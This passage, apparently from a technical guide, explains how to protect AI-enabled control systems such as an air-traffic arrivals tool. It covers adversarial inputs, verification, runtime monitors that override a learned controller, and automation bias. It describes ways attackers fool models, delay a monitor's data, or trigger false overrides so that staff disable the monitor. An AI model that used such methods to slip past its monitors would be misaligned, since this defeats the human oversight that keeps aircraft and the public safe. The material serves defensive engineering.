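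Sensors that look independent may share a source. EASA lists errors in positions that combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which track an aircraft's movement from inside it. Inertial sensors don't need a radio signal, but faulty satellite data can corrupt the combined position. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, also warns that interference has affected systems that nobody had recognised as dependent on satellite navigation. Engineers should trace each source back to the physical thing it measures before counting it as a separate check.

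Keeping older equipment is often the simplest way to get an independent source of data. EASA wants ground-based navigation aids to stay in service. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, IATA's head of operations and safety, Careen, also argues for keeping them until there are robust alternatives. Keeping them means paying to maintain equipment that may seem redundant on most days.

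Plausibility limits are simple enough to use everywhere. EASA looks for pairs of reported positions that an aircraft could not physically have flown between. If a broadcast position jumps three nautical miles in five seconds, the check catches it because the implied speed is 2,160 knots. An attacker who moves the position by the same distance over ten minutes adds only 18 knots, which looks like an ordinary change of speed. EASA's jamming indicator uses another simple test, which checks the accuracy category that aircraft include in their broadcasts. This helps when the equipment correctly reports a problem, but someone who invents a message can claim any accuracy.

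A similar simple check for the water tank is whether the change in its level matches the water pumped in minus the water drawn out. If the level sensor reads "full" for three hours while the pump is off and the flow meter shows the town drawing water, at least one instrument is wrong. An attacker trying to hide a falling level would have to falsify the flow reading too.

### Learned detectors and rare attacks

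A learned anomaly detector trains on records of normal operation and flags whatever looks different. It can detect combinations that a fixed rule would miss, such as several aircraft whose speeds are individually reasonable but don't fit the day's wind. It also flags harmless changes, such as a new runway layout. Because the detector is itself a learned model, an attacker may be able to design inputs that fool it.

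Carnaroli argues that existing anomaly tools already overwhelm analysts with alerts, and that AI can reduce the number by filtering out noise. But Carnaroli also notes that attacks are relatively rare, so developers have few labelled examples to train on. Because attacks are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Suppose a detector checks the data behind each of the arrivals tool's 200 recommendations an hour, for 16 hours a day. An attacker has falsified the data behind one recommendation in 100,000. The detector catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones (all figures are illustrative). In about a month, the tool makes 100,000 recommendations, and the expected number of alarms is

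- real: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1
- false: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Staff would get a false alarm roughly every half hour and would soon stop taking them seriously. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, one alarm in 11 would be real, and there would be about ten false alarms a month, few enough for staff to investigate.

Requiring two alarms in a row for the same pair of aircraft would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% only if the false alarms were independent. A faulty transponder will probably look just as strange on the second check as on the first.

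The same detector would be much more useful against common interference. If each of the 57 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in IATA's data happened on a different flight, a detector that catches 99% of losses and raises false alarms on 1% of normal flights would flag about 56 of the losses and nine normal flights. About six in seven alarms would be real. An operator should ask a supplier how many alarms to expect per day at its site and how many will be real, because it can't work out either number from a claim of "99% accuracy" alone.

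Combining evidence from several aircraft also reduces false alarms. EASA's indicator counts an area as jammed only when several aircraft there report poor accuracy after a long enough period of good signals, so one broken receiver doesn't trigger it. This rule works for interference over a wide area, but it would miss an attacker who falsifies the position of a single aircraft.

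## Making the model hold up against manipulated inputs

Plausibility checks on sensor data have to tolerate small errors, since readings from working instruments never match exactly. An attacker can exploit that tolerance because learned models sometimes react strongly to changes too small for the checks to catch. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for such a change in advance.

### Small changes with large effects

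An input altered in this way is called an adversarial input. Let f be the model, x a genuine input, and ε (epsilon) the largest change under consideration. An adversarial input is any x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The double bars stand for the size of the change. Some researchers measure it by the largest change to any single number in the input. Others use straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If no adversarial input exists within ε of x, the model is locally robust at x. The definition suits a model that chooses a label, such as "stop sign". For the arrivals tool, which outputs a speed, the second condition would be that the output changes by more than, say, 10 knots.

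Learned models are open to this partly because training fits them to examples and does little to control what they do in between. Small changes also add up when a model has many inputs. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel may change by 0.01. Random changes mostly cancel out, and typically move the output by about

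0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01

An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower the rest. All the changes then push the same way, and the output moves by

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

or 100 times as much. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one within a small region. A camera system can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail against chosen noise of the same size. Keeping the weights secret helps less than it might seem, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

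### Physical tests

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing what its camera sees, though this is harder than editing an image file because the attacker can't set individual pixels, and the angle, distance and light keep changing. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier misread it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. They had built the classifier and knew its weights, which made the attack easier. Taking a majority vote over several frames would not have corrected the error, because the classifier misread most of them.

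In 2020 the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras in two 2016 Teslas misread it as 85 mph. The cruise control then began to accelerate the cars. A newer camera from the same supplier did not make the same mistake in McAfee's limited tests.

There is less public evidence about aircraft. EASA's machine-learning guidance includes a visual landing aid and an automatic taxiing system among its use cases, so manipulated inputs are a practical concern. But the best results on taxiing come from mathematical analysis of a controller that reads computer-generated images. This analysis can't show how the controller would respond to paint or stickers on a real taxiway.

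### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to include attacks in the training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce its average error L on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst nearby version of each example:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + d), y) over all ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

At each training step, the developer's software searches for the change d to the input that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the correct answer y anyway. The search makes training several times slower.

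In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested adversarial training on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3%. The researchers also trained a network against a single-step attack, which needs less computation. That network scored 95.1% against the single-step attack and zero against one that took many small steps.

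The 45.8% is therefore only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. Exhaustive search has exposed the same weakness in two small, adversarially trained text classifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that verification tools examined 1,080 regions around known sentences and, in 662 of them, found a point that changed the classifier's answer. Some of those points may not match any sentence a person could write, so the real weakness is probably smaller. Adversarial training is still worth doing because it makes attacks harder to find, but a developer can't use it alone to show that none exist.

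### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer.

Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy produces the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change smaller than

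R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.25, a top probability of 0.99 and a runner-up of 0.01, the radius is

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The guarantee works because a small change to the input shifts its noisy copies only slightly, so their new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. If the model gives the same answer for 99% of the original copies, no other answer can become the most common until the shift reaches R.

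In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the system has to estimate it from samples. If the model gives the same answer for 688 noisy copies in a row, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, that means running the model more than 20,000 times a second. The method uses only the network's outputs, though, so it works on networks too large for an exact proof.

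The radius is also small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.0015, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. A sticker that altered 1,000 of them by 0.5 would be a change of nearly 16, far outside the guarantee. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but hides details the model needs. With noise of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of the photographs in a large public collection, and provably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%.

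### Formal verification

Formal verification can cover a whole range of situations instead of only small changes to one input. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output must have. A program then tries to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region or to find a counterexample, but it may run out of time before doing either.

Most of the networks that engineers verify are built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. Once it's known which units are on, verification becomes a linear problem that computers solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method fast in every case.

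Modern tools avoid most of the combinations by working with bounds. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, −x), and the output is y = a + b. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a simple bound gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove this. The tool then splits the problem in two. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is at most 1. The property therefore holds for every x in the region. In a large network, good bounds immediately show which side of zero most units' inputs fall on, so the tool has to split only on the rest.

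### The ACAS Xu networks

The first well-known application was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turning left, turning right or carrying on. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

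Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. However many encounters engineers simulate, there are always untested inputs between them, so Katz and colleagues checked ten properties mathematically:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (lower is better) if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
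| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | 36 | Violated in 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 out of time |

The proofs for the first property took more than four and a half days of computing. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice and could reasonably keep advising a turn after the other aircraft was far away. The property was at fault, and retraining the networks to satisfy it might have made them worse.

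The violation in the last row was a real error. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or another weak left. The Reluplex program found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also looked for adversarial inputs around five arbitrary points. Three points were robust to every change they tried, up to 0.1 on the network's internal scale. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter the advice, so even a network with only five inputs can have this weakness.

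The work had two limits that still matter. The program used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not completely reliable. The properties concerned only the advice, so the researchers had not proved that aircraft following it would avoid each other.

### What tools can verify now

ACAS Xu has since become an easy test. At the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the networks. Three tools settled them all, finding that 139 properties held and 47 did not. Across the main part of the competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tool in 2025 settled 2,575, but the organisers have added many questions since, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

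Results from 2026 vary widely with the network and the property:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Best tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state | 80 of 80 settled: 68 hold, 12 violated |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a region | 186 of 186: 139 hold, 47 violated |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | The output stays close to that of a simple formula | 60 of 60: 59 hold, 1 violated |
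| Power-flow predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings respect the grid's limits, within a tolerance | 68 of 69: 62 hold, 6 violated |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200: all hold |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45: all violated |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small pixel changes | 18 of 18: all hold |

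A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. Tools proved every tested property of VGG16, the largest network, but some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The tools proved none of the properties of the traffic sign readers, which are about a hundredth of the size, and found counterexamples to most of them. The type of property matters more to a buyer than the size of the network. The proofs about controllers cover broad ranges of situations, while those about images cover tiny changes to individual photographs. All of these networks are far smaller than a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

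The tools can also be wrong. In 2026, one tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the overall winner gave one. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but a tool that wrongly answered "holds" every time would look just as good, because the winner's developers, who had proposed those questions, had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, it makes sense to run two unrelated tools on any property that matters. Doing so is getting easier. Two researchers used Claude to build the runner-up, which gave no incorrect answers, in two months.

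In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter property than the system needs, for example that a speed never exceeds 249 knots when the real limit is 250.

### What the defences leave open

Each guarantee covers a stated property within a stated region of inputs, and an attacker can use inputs outside that region. The stickers on the stop sign greatly changed a few patches of the image, so a proof about slight changes to every pixel would not have covered them. Engineers can choose a region that matches a particular attack, such as any change within a patch of a certain size, but only if they anticipate the attack.

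Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate. For the 2026 competition, one researcher trained image classifiers so that their robustness could be proved. When each colour value could change by up to 2 parts in 255, one of these networks was right on 83.5% of unaltered images and provably right on 66.0%. When the permitted change was 8 parts in 255, a network of the same design scored 57.2% and 35.5%. These are research benchmarks, and a network with a few well-chosen inputs may lose much less accuracy. But a control system that resists a rare attack and makes more mistakes in everyday operation could easily be less safe overall.

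A model should be robust to changes that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as a speck of dirt on a lens. But it still has to respond to changes that would matter if they were real. The arrivals tool, for example, has to react when the measured gap changes from four nautical miles to seven, even though an attacker may have falsified the reading. The sensor checks have to catch false data that look like a real situation.

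### What EASA asks for

EASA names robustness, along with the absence of unintended behaviour, among the main challenges its machine-learning guidance addresses. The details were already taking shape in a 2021 draft. Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA presentation, quotes objectives under which a developer should

- provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", meaning figures for how well the model will perform on data it has not seen;
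- verify the trained model against its requirements, and document which requirements the verification covers;
- analyse the robustness or stability of both the training algorithm and the trained model.

EASA said "the main challenge" was to guarantee that a model generalises, performing adequately on unseen operational data (Aviation Today, 2021). A simple way to get such a guarantee is to count errors on independent test cases. If a model makes no errors in 100,000 cases, its true error rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At 200 recommendations an hour, that could still mean an error every 167 hours.

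The figure is valid only if operating conditions resemble the tests. Brat warns that neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a developer who puts some in the training set and others in the test set will greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. NASA's researchers separated the two sets in time, and also built a series of test sets that differed more and more from the training data to see where performance dropped. For the arrivals tool, radar tracks from one storm likewise shouldn't appear in both sets. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can pick the rare inputs on which the model fails, so robustness has to be analysed separately.

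EASA describes the guidance as a first set of objectives. It plans to use results from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, to work out acceptable ways of meeting them. EASA has since opened consultation on a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more autonomous systems. Developers can use the objectives now to plan their evidence, but meeting them does not guarantee approval.

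### What the arrivals tool's supplier could prove

Suppose the arrivals tool's model is a small ReLU network, similar in size to one from ACAS Xu. Its supplier could try to prove this property (the figures are illustrative):

*For every measured gap up to 4.5 nautical miles, and every combination of speeds and winds in the approved range, the speed recommended for the aircraft behind is no higher than the measured speed of the aircraft in front.*

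The property involves only simple comparisons of the network's inputs and output, so existing tools should be able to prove or disprove it. The extra half mile allows for radar error, so if the radar is never wrong by more than that, the proof covers every pair of aircraft that are actually within four miles of each other. The supplier would have to repeat the proof after each retraining because the parameters change, but that might take only minutes for a network this small.

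The supplier can't prove from the network alone that two aircraft will never come within three miles of each other, because that also depends on the pilots, the wind and whether the readings are accurate. If an attacker makes a gap of four miles read as seven, the proof doesn't cover the input the network receives. Extending the property to seven miles would not solve the problem, because speeding up may be the right advice when the gap really is seven miles.

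## Enforcing safe limits while the system runs

No proof about the arrivals tool's model can guarantee a three-mile gap between aircraft, so an operator can instead check the gap itself while the tool runs. Runtime assurance works this way, using a simple, verified monitor to override a complex controller before the system leaves a safe region.

### How an override works

Suppose a learned model runs the pump for the drinking-water tank. The model is the complex controller. A small separate circuit with its own level sensor is the monitor, and a float switch that starts the pump at a low level is the fallback. The system repeats four steps:

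1. The model proposes a command, such as "pump off".
2. The monitor reads the level and works out whether the float switch could still keep the town supplied if the pump obeyed the model until the next check.
3. If it could, the command goes to the pump.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor disconnects the model and the float switch takes over.

The test in step 2 is the switching rule. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such rule, which calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran the process for one more cycle and the safety controller ran it from then on.

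The rule has to look ahead because a process can be within its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit the wall, but nothing can now prevent it. If v is the car's speed and a is how fast the brakes can slow it, the car is safe only while its distance d from the wall satisfies

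d ≥ v² / 2a

A vehicle travelling at 100 mph (about 45 metres per second), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs about 125 metres to stop. The limit is the wall, but the monitor has to start braking at least that far before it.

The monitor's proof covers any command the complex controller might send, so a supplier can retrain the model without repeating the proof. The proof also holds whether a dangerous command comes from an honest mistake, a backdoor or an intruder. The monitor appeals to defenders mainly because it can stop attacks that nobody has thought of.

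But Hobbs and colleagues warn that an override adds cost and complexity and gives an attacker more components to target. They advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In 2001 Lui Sha described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Early versions ran the complex controller, the monitor and the fallback as programs on one computer, so a fault in the operating system could disable all three. Later versions moved the monitor and the fallback to separate hardware.

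*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used that separation to defend against malware. The work was a response to Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from operators. In one case, Stuxnet drove a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. A separate monitor that measured the frequency could have caught this without any information about the worm.

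One monitor is meant to keep the equipment safe even if an attacker has full control of the main computer. It also times the control program, because inserted code takes time to run. In a laboratory test on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base, the monitor detected timing changes of 0.6 microseconds. The design assumes that only authorised engineers can reach the trusted hardware and that nobody updates the system remotely. AI suppliers often send remote updates, so an operator who wants this protection should give suppliers access to the model but not the monitor.

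ASTM, a standards organisation, published its first runtime assurance standard, for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to crewed aircraft and to aviation systems on the ground, which would include the arrivals tool. It adds an input manager, which checks data before they reach the monitor. It also distinguishes the outer boundary, which the system must never cross, from an inner trigger threshold, where the fallback takes over. If the system crosses the outer boundary, the override has failed, even if no one is hurt.

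The standard also restricts where the complex controller may operate. If M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour, and F the set in which a fallback can keep the system safe, the permitted conditions are those in both:

permitted = M ∩ F

Nagarajan and colleagues add that the override needs the same level of assurance as the function it restrains. If a mistake by the model could cause a crash, the monitor has to meet the standard for equipment that could cause a crash.

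Most published uses of these limits on learned or highly autonomous controllers are still designs and trials. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone with an override that ends the flight before it strays over a populated area. An FAA specialist contributed a design for a learning autopilot that has the human pilot as a second fallback. The best evidence from regular service comes from a system that overrides people rather than an AI.

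### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) projects an F-16's path over a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In this system, the pilot is the complex controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

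Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, another developer, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory also says that flying into the ground causes three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of those.

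These rescues are good evidence that a simple override can save an aircraft after its main controller has failed, but they provide little evidence about attacks. Auto GCAS protects pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and its internal checks are for broken equipment. It has to rely on its navigation data and terrain map, and its record doesn't show what would happen if someone falsified them.

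The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The designers therefore wanted the system to wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. In flight tests, that point came about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a collision.

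The requirements also prohibit Auto GCAS from acting during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exceptions prevent accidents, but in a system that has to withstand attack, an attacker could fake the conditions that trigger them. Designers should keep such exceptions few and confirm each condition with data that an attacker can't easily change.

### When the arrivals tool's override has to fire

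*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. For the arrivals tool, the limit is a gap of three nautical miles. If the aircraft behind is 60 knots faster, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile a minute (all figures are illustrative).

The monitor takes 5 seconds to detect the problem. It then withdraws the tool's advice and displays a fixed instruction to turn the aircraft behind out of the queue. The air traffic controller takes 20 seconds to read this and radio the pilot, and the aircraft takes 15 seconds to turn far enough for the gap to stop closing. The trigger threshold is therefore

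3 + 1 × (5 + 20 + 15) / 60 ≈ 3.67 miles

| Seconds since the gap reached the threshold | Event | Gap in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gap reaches the threshold | 3.67 |
| 5 | The monitor withdraws the tool's advice | 3.58 |
| 25 | The air traffic controller finishes the radio call | 3.25 |
| 40 | The aircraft has turned and the gap stops closing | 3.00 |

If the override starts any later, the gap falls below three miles. ASTM requires designers to count every delay in this way, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The result also assumes perfect radar. If the radar could be wrong by half a mile, the threshold has to be half a mile higher.

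A fixed threshold of 3.67 miles would cause needless overrides when the gap is closing slowly. At a closing speed of 10 knots, the gap shrinks by only 0.11 miles in 40 seconds, so the override can wait until the gap is 3.11 miles. ASTM allows thresholds that change with conditions, but a threshold that depends on closing speed gives an attacker a second measurement to falsify.

The air traffic controller accounts for half of the 40 seconds. If the monitor sent the instruction straight to the aircraft, the threshold would fall to 3.33 miles. But the monitor would then need the authority to turn an aircraft and a secure link to it, and nobody would check a false alarm before the aircraft turned. At these speeds, the extra third of a mile is probably worth accepting to keep a person between the monitor and the aircraft.

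### Adding a 30-second delay

Suppose an attacker holds up the monitor's radar data by 30 seconds without changing them. Every reading is genuine, so checks on its value and origin find nothing wrong. The total delay is now 70 seconds, and by the time the aircraft has turned, the gap is

3.67 − 70 / 60 ≈ 2.5 miles

or half a mile below the minimum. Raising the threshold to 4.17 miles would make up for this delay but not for a longer one.

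Limiting the age of the data is better. If each reading carries an authenticated time stamp, the monitor can trigger the override whenever its latest reading is more than 6 seconds old. An attacker can then add at most 6 seconds of delay unnoticed, which uses up a tenth of a mile, so a threshold of 3.77 miles is enough. The monitor also needs a clock that the attacker can't change, or old data could pass as fresh.

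An age limit doesn't help if the delay comes after the alarm, for example because someone jams the radio call to the pilot. The tool's threat model left out attacks on that link, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Thapa and colleagues judge AI in infrastructure partly by the time from detection to containment, and an operator should measure all of that time, including how long people take to respond.

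### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor has to be simple enough to verify. The one for the arrivals tool compares a gap with a short formula, so engineers could check its code thoroughly. Other processes have safe regions too complicated to work out in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the fallback with checks made while the system runs. In simulations, this method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, the monitor does more work in each cycle, so it has more code to verify.

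The monitor and the fallback must also run correctly in every cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out. They can't be relied on to do so if an attacker who takes over the AI can also reach them, so they should share no software, computer or network with the AI. A second learned model makes a poor monitor because duplicated learned components often share faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes. It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

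Separate inputs are the hardest to arrange. If the monitor and the tool both read a gap of four miles as seven, the override never fires. The monitor should therefore use the authenticated radar, not the aircraft's own broadcasts. A single false reading can also trigger an override that is itself dangerous, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

The fallback must always have a safe state to reach. In *Certified Control* (2021), the recovery region is the set of conditions from which the simpler controller can always regain control. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as a safe state for aeroplanes, but that is safe only while the fuel lasts and the airspace is clear.

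The arrivals tool therefore needs a reserved area for aircraft that leave the queue. The area might have room for one aircraft but not for six, and a thunderstorm might close it. Under ASTM's rule, the airport should stop using the tool when the area lacks room or is closed, even if a stormy, busy hour is when the tool would help most. An attacker can also wait for such an hour, so the monitor should check that the area is free before letting the tool give advice that relies on it.

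### Triton

Attackers have reason to target the fallback first. In a petrochemical plant, the fallback is often a set of safety controllers called a safety instrumented system. In August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against these controllers at a Saudi refinery, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) reports that the malware altered the controllers' built-in software in memory, so the attackers could then send messages over the network to read or change the memory and run their own code.

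The Triton attack failed, and the safety system shut the plant down safely, according to OT Security Notes (2026). If the attack had succeeded, the plant could have kept running normally with no working protection until the attackers caused a dangerous condition or one arose by accident. Even without achieving its apparent goal, the attack disrupted production, because the safe response was to stop the plant.

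*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the malware did not rely on any inherent flaw in the manufacturer's products. Patches alone would therefore not have been an adequate defence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended restricting access to the controllers, which have a physical key switch. Operators should see an alarm whenever the switch is in the "Program" position. When it is in any other position, staff should remove the key and lock it away. They should also clean any laptop that has been on another network before connecting it to the safety network.

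A key switch is a good model for an AI system's monitor because a remote attacker can't turn it. For example, changing the arrivals tool's minimum gap could require a physical key at the airport as well as a password. Staff should not leave the key in the switch for convenience.

### Needless overrides as an attack

An attacker who can't disable the override can try to trigger it. The age limit on radar data, for instance, makes a delay disruptive instead of dangerous, because aircraft leave the queue whenever the data are late. The tool allows six extra landings an hour, so if each aircraft that turns away needs a second landing slot, six needless overrides an hour would cancel the tool's entire benefit.

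The attacker may also want staff to lose patience with the monitor. If one false pull-up could lead fighter pilots to switch off Auto GCAS, a week of false alarms might lead an airport to switch off its monitor, and the tool could then give dangerous advice unchecked. After a run of unexplained overrides, staff should disconnect the tool and keep the monitor running.

Using several monitors can make either attack harder, depending on how the system combines them. The table assumes that each monitor has its own inputs, so that an attacker has to defeat them one by one:

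| Rule | Monitors to defeat to block a real override | Monitors to fool to cause a needless one |
|---|---|---|
| Override if either of two monitors fires | 2 | 1 |
| Override only if both of two monitors fire | 1 | 2 |
| Override if at least two of three monitors fire | 2 | 2 |

For the arrivals tool, the first rule is better than the second, because a collision is far worse than a lost landing. The third rule resists both attacks, but the airport has to pay for a third independent source of data. The second rule could make sense where the fallback is hazardous, such as an emergency shutdown that strains old equipment.

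Researchers have also tried to reduce needless overrides by letting the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one, and proposes closer cooperation between the two. Information from the safe controller can help the complex one avoid the threshold, but anything the complex controller sends back could help an attacker reach the monitor.

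The designer also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regains control as soon as the danger has passed, an attacker can make the system switch back and forth, which ASTM tells designers to prevent. If it stays off until someone has investigated, a single false trigger can interrupt service for hours. The arrivals tool could combine the two approaches by resuming its advice automatically after an isolated override but stopping after the third in an hour. Air traffic controllers would then space the aircraft themselves until staff had found the cause.

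## Keeping people able to take over, and responding to an attack

Many safeguards for AI-enabled control systems depend on a person to spot the problem or take over once the AI has stopped. For example, air traffic controllers are supposed to space the aircraft themselves when the arrivals tool's override fires for the third time in an hour. EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person's role to be workable, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover.

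### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but one of the clearest measurements comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

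An attacker who corrupts a working tool doesn't need to build trust first, because months of good advice have already done so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a smaller effect when it compared US military cadets with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, which would help an attacker who wants staff to ignore a working tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so an operator should measure it among its own staff, for example by planting wrong advice in simulator sessions.

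Some remedies are simple. The same report describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting one of the arrivals tool's speeds should therefore take no more keystrokes than accepting it. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Participants did better if they had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system's output.

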